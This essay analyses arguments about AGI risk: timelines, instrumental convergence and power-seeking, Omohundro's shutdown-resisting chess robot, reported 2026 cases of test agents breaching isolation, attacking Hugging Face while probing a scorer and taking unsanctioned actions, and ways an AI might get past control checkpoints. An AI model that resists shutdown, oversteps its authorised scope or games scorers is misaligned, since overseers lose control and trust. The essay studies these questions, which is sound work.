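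In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopt what they call the "uncertain timelines assumption". They consider it plausible that the kind of AI they are planning for, which would match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, will exist by 2030. They therefore concentrate on "anytime" measures, which developers could quickly add to the way they build AI now. They leave out more fundamental research that might take many years, even though it could eventually provide greater safety.

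Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi were too cautious about their own fields, but experts can also be too hopeful. Shah and colleagues quote Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. They also cite Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts contradicted one another and did no better than amateurs. A suspiciously large number of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, which is well within the assumption but more specific than his colleagues have been.

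The "anytime" approach assumes that AGI will resemble the systems companies build today, rather than assuming when it will arrive. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their plans will no longer be suitable if a new method replaces the current one. The assumption makes most sense for the early dates that worry them most, because an early AGI is more likely to resemble present systems. Someone also has to do the slower research, in case AGI arrives in 2045 and works differently.

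The speed of progress matters as well as the date. In July 2026 Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely. He argued that if AI systems began to improve themselves and packed five years of progress into one, people might never see the smaller accidents that usually lead to regulation. Carlsmith gives his fourth premise a probability of only 65 per cent partly because he expects plenty of such warnings before anything does $1 trillion of damage. A sudden jump in 2045 could therefore be more dangerous than gradual progress that reaches the same level in 2032.

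### When 1 per cent is enough

Some people who worry about AI think they can skip most of this arithmetic. They argue that ASI is possible in principle, and that nobody can be sure it is more than a decade away or that we would survive it. They conclude that there is at least a 1 per cent chance that people will build something within ten years that might kill everyone, and that this justifies precautions now. Ord has pointed out that a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than died in the Second World War.

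The argument uses a 1 per cent chance of *building* ASI, but the death toll assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction, which is a much greater risk. Multiplying the chance of building ASI by the 7.9 per cent that Carlsmith's other premises give puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,300. That still comes to some six million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone, but a speaker who treats the two probabilities as the same overstates the risk more than tenfold.

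Anyone who cites a risk of "even 1 per cent" should also state the period it covers. A risk of 1 per cent a year from 2026 to 2070 adds up to about 36 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the figure covers the whole period.

The main objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor make with Pascal's wager, is that even a tiny probability of harm can justify anything if the harm is large enough. In a version philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to torture a trillion people. You are almost certain he is lying, but a tiny probability multiplied by a trillion victims may still outweigh the loss of your wallet, and if it doesn't, he can threaten more people.

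The mugger wins only because he can threaten any number of victims. Extinction would prevent an unknown and perhaps enormous number of future lives, so people who count those lives are vulnerable to the same trick. The trick stops working if we count only the eight billion people alive now.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
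| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

If the risk were one in a billion, hardly any expensive measure would be worth it unless we counted future generations, but a 1 per cent risk can justify such measures without counting them. People also treat risks of this size as serious in their own lives. Bates says a 1.6 per cent chance of dying would make it very hard to decide whether to donate bone marrow to save a stranger.

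Even a real 1 per cent risk of extinction doesn't justify every policy, because a policy's benefit depends on how it changes the risk. If a halt to AI development cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would save eight million lives on average. If it raised the chance to 1.1 per cent, the kind of outcome Narayanan and Kapoor fear from restrictions, eight million more people would die on average. A government therefore needs some evidence that its policy will help. It could almost never get such evidence for a risk of one in a billion, since a policy might just as easily create an equally remote danger.

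Narayanan and Kapoor also showed that we cannot learn from any realistic track record whether a forecaster who puts the risk at 1 per cent should have said one in a million. But we can examine her reasoning. Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 1 per cent if their probabilities average about 46 per cent, and to one in a million if they average 10 per cent. So someone who thinks the danger is negligible has to reject several of the premises with some confidence, or one of them with great confidence, as Milton Mueller does when he calls AGI an illusion. Either position requires some knowledge of what these systems will be like.

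A government should take a 1 per cent estimate as seriously as any other 1 per cent chance of a disaster if it comes from steps like these, each of which is reasonably likely and open to challenge. It can reasonably ignore the estimate if a forecaster chose 1 per cent only because a lower number would have seemed dismissive.

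## What can be known about the motives of a system not yet built?

Two of Joseph Carlsmith's premises concern the aims of machines that nobody has built, and Rodney Brooks would say that nobody can know those aims. Defenders of the premises reply that some means are useful for almost any end. A burglar, a hospital and a touring orchestra have very different goals, but all need money, so a stranger could predict that each will try to get some. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided it into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

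A system's goal here means whatever its choices work towards, as a chess program's choices work towards checkmate. A machine doesn't need feelings to have a goal in this sense. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else.

### Any goal, similar means

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, we can infer little about a system's final goal from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as continued operation, better technology and more resources.

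| | Step in the argument | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends | Intelligence doesn't include choosing good ends |
| 2 | That skill can serve any final goal | A system's goals are separate from its reasoning |
| 3 | A very intelligent machine could therefore have almost any final goal | Nothing further, but this is only a possibility |
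| 4 | The machine has a final goal that extends into the future | Its goals are stable, and it plans over long periods |
| 5 | For most such goals, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources | Nobody checks it closely enough to make this costly |
| 6 | An intelligent machine will notice this and act on it | It has no other goal that outweighs the gain |

Bostrom offers the orthogonality thesis only as a claim about what is logically possible. If he is right, we can't assume that a clever enough machine will be kind, but it doesn't follow that an unkind one is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI move without justification from saying that unkind machines are possible to saying that they are likely.

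If designers can reliably give a machine the goal they choose, we can also predict its goal by asking them. If they build it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Today's developers do neither. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says that AI is grown more than designed. Language models learn from what people have written, but this is a much looser form of inheritance. That leaves convergent means as the main basis for prediction. Even so, Bostrom thinks we can predict only what kinds of means a system will seek, not how it will get them, because a very intelligent system may find ways that don't occur to us.

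### A chess robot that gains by staying on

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk about his paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which he says will resist being turned off unless its designers are very careful.

Suppose the robot wins six games a day, and its only goal is to win as many games as possible over the next 300 days. Its owner decides to scrap it tonight. If the robot complies, it wins no more games. If it resists, with a 10 per cent chance of success, it can expect 0.1 × 300 × 6 = 180 more wins. Resisting is the better choice even though the robot places no value on its own survival.

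| Situation | Expected wins if it complies | Expected wins if it resists | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner will scrap it tonight | 0 | 180 | Resist |
| The same, but its goal covers only today's games, which are over | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| The owner will switch it off for one day, but will scrap it if he catches it resisting | 1,794 | 180 | Comply |
| The owner will scrap it tonight, but its designers made resisting count as the loss of 2,000 wins | 0 | −1,820 | Comply |

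The robot resists only if its goal extends into the future, its owner's checks don't deter it, and it cares about nothing except winning. Checks deter the robot in the third row because it has 1,794 wins to lose. In the first row, the owner is going to scrap it anyway, so he has nothing left to threaten it with. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest when an owner has decided to scrap a system, which may be when he most needs it to obey.

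Omohundro doubts that designers can rely on giving a system a dislike of some action, because a capable system would treat the dislike as a problem to work around. But a robot that really counts resisting its owner as a loss seems to have no reason to work around the penalty, just as an honest person doesn't look for ways around their own honesty. The hard part is defining "resisting" so that the penalty covers everything the owner would object to.

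A modest goal does less than an early deadline to limit the resources a machine will use. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always use more resources to recheck the count, as long as checking has no downside for it.

The argument also depends on the robot keeping the same goal. Omohundro expects advanced systems to have stable goals because inconsistent ones are wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ending up better off. He thinks a system that can improve itself will remove such flaws, settle on one consistent scale of value, and then protect that scale from change. Bostrom, who with Omohundro did most to establish the theory, is less sure that advanced systems will be so consistent, since an agent loses little by having inconsistent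 beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker who can exploit them. He also points out that people willingly change their final goals, as when they decide to have a child whom they expect to love for its own sake.

### Tax returns and coffee

Yann LeCun objects that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. People want status and survival because evolution shaped them as a social species. Machines did not evolve that way, so he thinks they would have no drive to dominate unless someone built one in.

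Bostrom agrees with much of this. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would share human tastes. A machine could be stranger than any alien, and need not care about its reputation or even its survival.

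But the convergence argument doesn't need a drive in LeCun's sense, which is why Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's use of the word. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, he says, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with everything else they want. Similarly, Stuart Russell argues that a robot's makers don't need to build in self-preservation, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

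Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so he thinks engineers would have to remove the dangerous tendency, whereas LeCun thinks they would have to add it. The chess robot example supports Omohundro on whether a system would try to stay switched on. LeCun's objection is much stronger on whether it would try to dominate, because a robot that keeps itself on until it has made the coffee is still far from seeking power over people.

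### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

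To escape human control, a machine would need greater general intelligence than people have. To keep pursuing a bizarre goal, it would need only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set. A being with general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, as people often do. If the two premises, that a machine could escape control and that it could keep pursuing a bizarre goal, are about different abilities, they don't together support the conclusion that one machine could do both.

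Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Existing game programs are superhuman but harmless, because they represent nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, the improved program would have to consider things outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that its chances would improve if it dominated the world. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They can find no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it couldn't. They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

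The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could consider whether some things matter more than Go without accepting that they do, just as it could consider whether the moon consists of green cheese. To decide whether one goal is better than another, a machine needs a standard, and that standard is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, when considering whether to protect ecosystems instead, will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for unusual cases, such as a stronger machine that promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the first machine changes its goal and threatens to smash the mountain if it refuses.

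The comparison with the army supports Häggström. The general gives up a battle to win the war, so her reflection doesn't change her final goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and find a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone must lead to decency. It is less useful as a prediction, because it assumes a machine with one final goal that it knows exactly. The reply is true by definition, so no behaviour could count against it, but we can't use it to predict whether any real machine will have such a goal.

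Häggström thinks that people lack a clear view of their own final goals, and that this makes us comparatively easy to influence. Systems that learn from human writing might resemble us in this way, with aims that shift depending on the last argument they read or whoever they interact with. Such a system would be less likely to hold to one goal against all opposition, but its next goal would also be harder to predict.

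There may also be moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals, and a very intelligent machine might discover and act on them. Häggström leaves this possibility unsettled. Bostrom replies that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts. It would be unwise to rely on the machine having that faculty, especially as Müller and Cannon think a superintelligent being might find some good arguments for human extinction. They also say that they may have made a mistake, and that a purely instrumental system could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Even if their argument is right, it rules out only one way the damage could happen.

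### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful and separates three claims about it. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals to reach them. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The third is that many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but he finds that its defenders often state only the first and assume that the others follow.

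His example is money, which he wants because it would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most don't find the prospect appealing.

A misaligned machine may lack the scruples people have, but Thorstad argues that the term "misaligned" is far too broad. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires a system that is almost indifferent to disempowering humanity, and the known examples of misplaced goals are nothing like that. They involve simple systems in small artificial worlds. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another, trained where there were plenty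 of trees, went on to cut down all the trees in new places.

Russell imagines a more alarming case, in which a superintelligent machine is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that systems with so much knowledge of human values are much less likely to misread an instruction in this way.

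That conversation is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. But people who can explain why cheating is wrong sometimes cheat, so the conversation is weaker evidence of what an agent would do several hours into a difficult task, when the forbidden step is small and nobody has asked for its moral opinion.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a much simplified version, a robot's goals depend only on its final state. It ends up in a single state, "off", if someone switches it off, but can reach any of 99 others if it stays on. If we assign values to the 100 states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice 99 times out of 100.

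Thorstad objects that this is at most an argument about avoiding shutdown, and that disempowering humanity is a much bigger step. In an example he calls Dreamland, he replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the robot does things like counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, the same way of counting makes it the best choice in 1,000 cases out of 1,099, or 91 per cent. Either merely adding harmless states solves the shutdown problem, or a sensible machine would see that all these states are much like being off, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

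This is the partition problem that undermined Scott Alexander's 50 per cent rule, since the answer depends on how the possible states are listed. Thorstad's last objection arises from the same problem. Developers train a particular system in a particular way instead of assigning its values at random, so we learn very little about its actual values from the fact that most reshuffled versions of them would make it avoid shutdown.

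Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the claim that they will. It shows that, on some definitions of power, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But it also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of positions, because sometimes we can't say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and get an equal chance of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth should take the first position, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a five in six chance of one. An agent that likes just one outcome should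 take the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is one in two instead of one in three.

The exception is near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every agent would find it useful, whatever its goals. Even then an agent has to compare the attempt with what it already has. If complete control is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt is worth 0, and carrying on peacefully is worth v, then an attempt with a chance q of success pays only when

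q > v

An agent that already gets 80 per cent of what it could ever want should try to take control only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of winning. An agent that wants to cover the planet with chess computers has almost nothing it wants, so it would try even if its odds were very poor. Scruples like Thorstad's make control less valuable to an agent that can gain it only through harm, and an agent with strong enough scruples never tries.

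Tarsney expects convergence to be much less informative about a world with many rival systems, where even the strongest has no realistic prospect of anything like absolute power. Bostrom made a similar qualification earlier. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have anything close to random goals. But he adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, which is hard to dispute.

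Thorstad seems to be right that nobody has shown that most capable agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He has not shown that they wouldn't, and doesn't claim to. His reasons for optimism come from the way today's language models learn about human values, so those reasons apply to AGI only if it learns in much the same way.

### What a simple model leaves out

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a better model, with fewer arbitrary choices than Turner's, would need to contain. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal would result in human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme, but they take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

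Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They could settle the matter with a model that is wrong about many things, as long as it includes the Moon's motion, since Bob's objection depends on it. Kovarik and colleagues then go through the argument for extinction in the same way.

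| What the argument claims | What a model needs in order to test it |
|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things like "human" and "harm" that consist of smaller parts, not ready-made labels |
| A slightly wrong goal gives a system reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources | A world in which almost anything can come apart |
| People depend on those surroundings to live | Extinction as a possible outcome |
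| A powerful enough system will find a way past restrictions | Other agents to work through, a way for the system to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the same world, or effects its designers didn't know about |

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and a team of outstanding experts must be able to find the best strategy in it and prove that it is best. This last requirement conflicts with the others, because each feature that makes a model more relevant also makes it harder to solve. Experts can solve small puzzles and some forms of poker, but a model of poker doesn't include actions such as dismantling the table. The real world includes everything the argument mentions, but nobody can calculate the best strategy in it.

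The chess robot fails the first test in the table because "resist" is a ready-made option with a known chance of success. The example can show why a system might have a reason to resist, but not whether the owner would win. Turner's robot has the same limitation, since being switched off is one of its moves.

Experiments are a risky alternative to models, because a full test of the hypothesis could kill everyone, and even indirect tests usually require building more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that, whether or not the danger is real, its causes may be "invisible to current scientific methods".

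Brooks would probably see this as a belief that nothing can count against. But the problem applies equally to reassuring models. A simple model may show an AI system behaving well only because the model contains nothing for it to dismantle and nobody for it to manipulate. Kovarik and colleagues leave open two ways to avoid the problem. No real system may ever be able to pursue a goal to such an extreme, or researchers may be able to split the problem into smaller questions that they can study separately. One such question is whether an agent stays within the limits people set for it, which researchers can now study without imagining a hypothetical robot.

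### What agents did in 2026

When an agent does something its developers didn't want, it may have a motive of its own, in which case it would have done the same thing even if that didn't help with its task. It may instead be pursuing its task by means that nobody allowed. Or the test's designers may have made a mistake, such as leaving the limits unclear.

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because resisting helps it win games. It has no motive of its own, of the kind people imagine in a rebellious machine. Finding that an agent was only trying to do its job is therefore not evidence against instrumental convergence, which predicts this sort of behaviour.

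In July, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

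This looks much more like pursuit of a task than hostility or a wish for power. A student who wants good marks would like to see the marking scheme, whatever the subject. Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. But developers also reward models for high scores in reinforcement learning, so an interest in scorers may come from that training rather than from anything common to all intelligent agents.

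The test was partly to blame, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had tried but failed to isolate them. That explains how they were able to do it, but it doesn't make a real company's servers a legitimate target. About 500 agents took no part, so joining wasn't automatic. To investigate the cause, someone could repeat the test in a safe simulation and tell the agents beforehand exactly how the scorer worked. METR's explanation would look right if the attacks stopped, but if they continued, the agents would have had some other reason.

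The case is relevant to AGI if companies build it from similar agents and train it with automatic scoring. It also shows that many agents can work together towards a goal nobody assigned to them, whereas most of the theory describes a single machine. But finding out about a scorer is a limited goal, and nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that the agents wanted to keep control of what they had broken into.

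The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate for the same test could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. If the actions had fallen at random, they would have been spread across about 18 runs. Their concentration in 10 suggests that something about those runs made repeated overstepping more likely, perhaps a task that was hard to finish within the rules or an early decision that the agent kept building on.

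"Unsanctioned" means that nobody had authorised the action. The term covers both an employee who fixes a colleague's file without asking and one who steals from the safe. The count doesn't show which of these the agents resembled, so it is weak evidence of a motive, but it is better evidence that instructions don't reliably limit what agents do. At the same rate, a company running a thousand similar jobs a day would find at least one such action in about 80 of them. Ordinary work may well produce fewer, since testers often choose situations that put an agent under pressure.

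OpenAI seems to have met a similar problem with one of its products. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This report deserves more weight than a typical launch announcement because a company gives up money when it holds back a finished product. But an overeager assistant would also overstep its scope, and outsiders can't tell from the report how serious the failures were or how much the test design contributed to them.

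The shelving is a problem for the optimistic part of Thorstad's argument. GPT-6.1 Astra was far more capable than the GPT-4o he questioned, and presumably at least as good at explaining why an agent should respect its limits, yet it didn't reliably respect its own. Better language models seem to learn to understand instructions more easily than they learn to follow them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the release shows only that the company judged the remaining risk acceptable.

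Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 points the other way, rating the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic knows the model better than anyone else does, but it also sells the model. A risk rating also covers more than motives. A model can be low-risk because it has good aims, because it isn't capable of doing much harm, or because people are watching it closely. The rating is useful to customers for judging this model in its present circumstances, but a more capable successor with more freedom would need a new rating even if its aims were the same.

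The comparison between q and v explains why good behaviour today may tell us little about AGI. Suppose one system would never seize power, and another would do so as soon as its chance of success passed 50 per cent. At present both have practically no chance, so neither tries, and we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. Bostrom warned about this in 2012, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The machine cooperates with people only while that produces more digits than destroying them would.

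An agent that oversteps its limits to get a better score may be an early form of a system that would sacrifice anything for its goal, or it may be like Thorstad, who admits to bending his scruples from time to time but wouldn't rob a bank. Testers could investigate this by giving agents a series of tasks in which the forbidden shortcut does more and more simulated harm. If agents take small liberties but almost always stop at serious harm, Thorstad's comparison with people becomes more convincing. If they take the shortcut just as often however much harm it does, his critics can say that the agents have no scruples. The results would be hard to trust for any agent that could tell the harm was simulated.

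## Can anything useful be done before AGI's properties are known?

Researchers who test the limits of what today's agents will do hope that the results will also apply to AGI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most work of this kind should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he agreed that advanced AI will deserve a lot of effort at some point, but thought it was probably too early for that effort.

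### Waiting for a design

Hanson thinks the time to build up a research field is shortly before you need it, for two main reasons. People will know more later about how AI systems work, who buys them and what jobs they do, and anyone who saves the money now will have more to spend then. He asks us to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the task of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field to study these problems, but it would have been useless.

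Both reasons depend on when AGI arrives. If savings earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century, but to only $1.28 million in five years. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, so his advice fitted his forecast. Someone who agrees with Shane Legg that there is an even chance of AGI by 2028 gains little by saving the money.

The comparison with preparing for nuclear weapons in the year 1000 is also weaker now, because researchers can experiment on agents that may resemble AGI's predecessors, while nobody then had even a weak nuclear bomb to study. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* lists several questions that can be worked on without a design for AGI, such as whether to build agents with explicit goals or tools that only help people, and how to define "limited impact" as a specification that an engineer could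 follow. It also agrees with Hanson that there will be even more to do later.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on Overcoming Bias that imagines a taxi firm using AI for its scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an entire firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already have methods for dealing with managers and generals who stop obeying, and these mostly work. Hanson would rather rely on those methods, and on liability insurance where bystanders might get hurt, than plan controls for machines whose work nobody has yet seen in detail.

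This assumes that many AI systems of similar ability will compete, so that none can overpower the others. The alternative is what Hanson calls "lumpy" progress, which comes in a few large jumps. If human-level AI could appear complete at any moment, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of its arriving next year would be about 0.5 per cent. Hanson grants that this would justify doing something now, but he doubts that progress is so lumpy. The best locomotives of each period, for example, improved mostly in small steps.

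Progress in small steps can still be fast. The time horizons METR measures for AI systems have grown enormously, though no single jump accounts for most of the growth. Gradual progress gives people time to react only if they can react faster than the systems improve.

Rodney Brooks also expects plenty of warning. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that before anyone builds a superintelligence that wants to get rid of us, there will be less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and before those, "really grumpy" ones. He expects people to adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way. The agents of 2026 fit this account fairly well, since they have broken into companies' systems without doing irreparable harm, and their developers have had a chance to learn from it. But a machine like Nick Bostrom's calculator of pi would give no such warning, because it would cooperate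 for as long as it was weak.

### Five places to stop

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a more formal version of this hope, the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, from articles and interviews. Its premises are that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, which the argument lists, and that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

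| Decision | Why people might stop the danger there | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build ASI | They can simply decline | They may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and rivals may not stop |
| Whether to give up control of its energy and chips | It would need people to supply them | It could make money on financial markets, or deceive people into helping |
| Whether to automate the whole economy | Until then, it would depend on human workers | It could manipulate the economy that already exists |
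| Whether to give it access to weapons | Governments can refuse | It could hack its way in |
| Whether to shut it down | People would notice the threat | It could have made copies, or be so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that a shutdown did great damage |

The psychologist Steven Pinker relies on people's ability to choose what they build, and his answer to an imagined doomsday computer is "don't build one". But being able to avoid a danger doesn't guarantee that people will avoid it, and they often fail to prevent wars that they could have prevented.

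Swoboda and colleagues expect the last four checkpoints to fail because ASI, by definition, would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. But that definition doesn't establish that ASI would defeat each checkpoint. Even a very intelligent system would need time to build a chip factory, and Brooks could fairly ask what such a system would be unable to do.

Their case is stronger if the checkpoints are likely to fail together, as they may if all five depend on the same supervisors. Suppose each checkpoint has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous system. If the chances are independent, the system has about a 3 per cent chance of getting past all five. But if a single skill, such as deceiving its supervisors, would get it past all of them, its chance is 50 per cent, the same as with one checkpoint.

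Swoboda and colleagues find the decision not to build ASI more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger and then cooperate. Models can gain new abilities without warning, and tools for examining their inner workings sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations, so experts may not agree that a system is dangerous until it is too late. On cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

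Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and then turn off the computers. The Hugging Face attack gives a small indication of how people might respond. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. People did notice and act, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI made that connection.

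### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A simple calculation shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if nobody does anything special about it, and L the loss if it happens. Acting now costs c and removes a share e of the risk. Someone who waits has a chance w of getting a warning in time, and can then spend d to remove a share f. The expected costs are

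acting now: c + (1 − e)rL

waiting: w[d + (1 − f)rL] + (1 − w)rL

Acting now is cheaper when

rL(e − wf) > c − wd

The left side is the extra loss that acting now prevents, and the right side is the extra money it costs. A simplifying assumption is that the warning is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so someone who waits may also pay for false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss would be 1,000 units. Acting now costs 5 units and removes 30 per cent of the risk. Acting late removes 60 per cent because engineers know the design by then, as Hanson expects, but it costs 10 units because the work is rushed.

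| Risk (r) | Chance of a warning in time (w) | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 34 | Wait |
| 5% | 20% | 40 | 46 | Act now |
| 20% | 80% | 145 | 112 | Wait |
| 20% | 20% | 145 | 178 | Act now |

In this example, making the risk four times as large never changes which option is better, but changing the chance of a warning does at both levels of risk. The two options are equally good when that chance is 50 per cent, and this threshold is the same for both risks only because late action is twice as effective and twice as expensive. More generally, when the expected loss is far greater than the costs, acting now is better if the chance of a warning (w) is less than about e/f, the effectiveness of early action divided by that of late action. The size of the risk then hardly affects the choice between acting now and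 acting late, but it still determines whether to act at all. If the risk is below about 1.7 per cent, neither kind of action in this example is worth its cost.

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky could therefore agree on the size of the risk and still give opposite advice. A useful warning has to appear, people have to believe it, and enough time has to remain to act on it. If each of these is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, w, the probability of all three, is only about 51 per cent.

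A government can also act now and then act again if a warning comes. Suppose late action removes 60 per cent of the risk left after the early work. With a 5 per cent risk and an 80 per cent chance of a warning, doing both costs 31.2 units, less than either choice alone. The option of acting later therefore justifies skipping early work only if that work uses up something people will need later or turns out to concern the wrong kind of machine.

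Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations like this as a basis for policy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that we don't even know whether a policy would raise or lower it. If acting now raised the risk from 5 to 5.5 per cent, the expected loss in this example would be 60 units, compared with 50 for doing nothing. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology adds that r is hard to define for AI. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to divert it. But companies already try to make AI controllable because customers want products that work, so it is unclear what "doing nothing special" would mean. These are good reasons not to put real forecasts into the formula and follow the answer, but the chance of a warning is still just as important.

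### Restraint in a race

Many people think restraint will fail even if it is warranted, because a company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals and may barely reduce the danger. A commenter on Overcoming Bias says a pause "will never fly" because AI research is too widely distributed and too valuable. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is some evidence for this view. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

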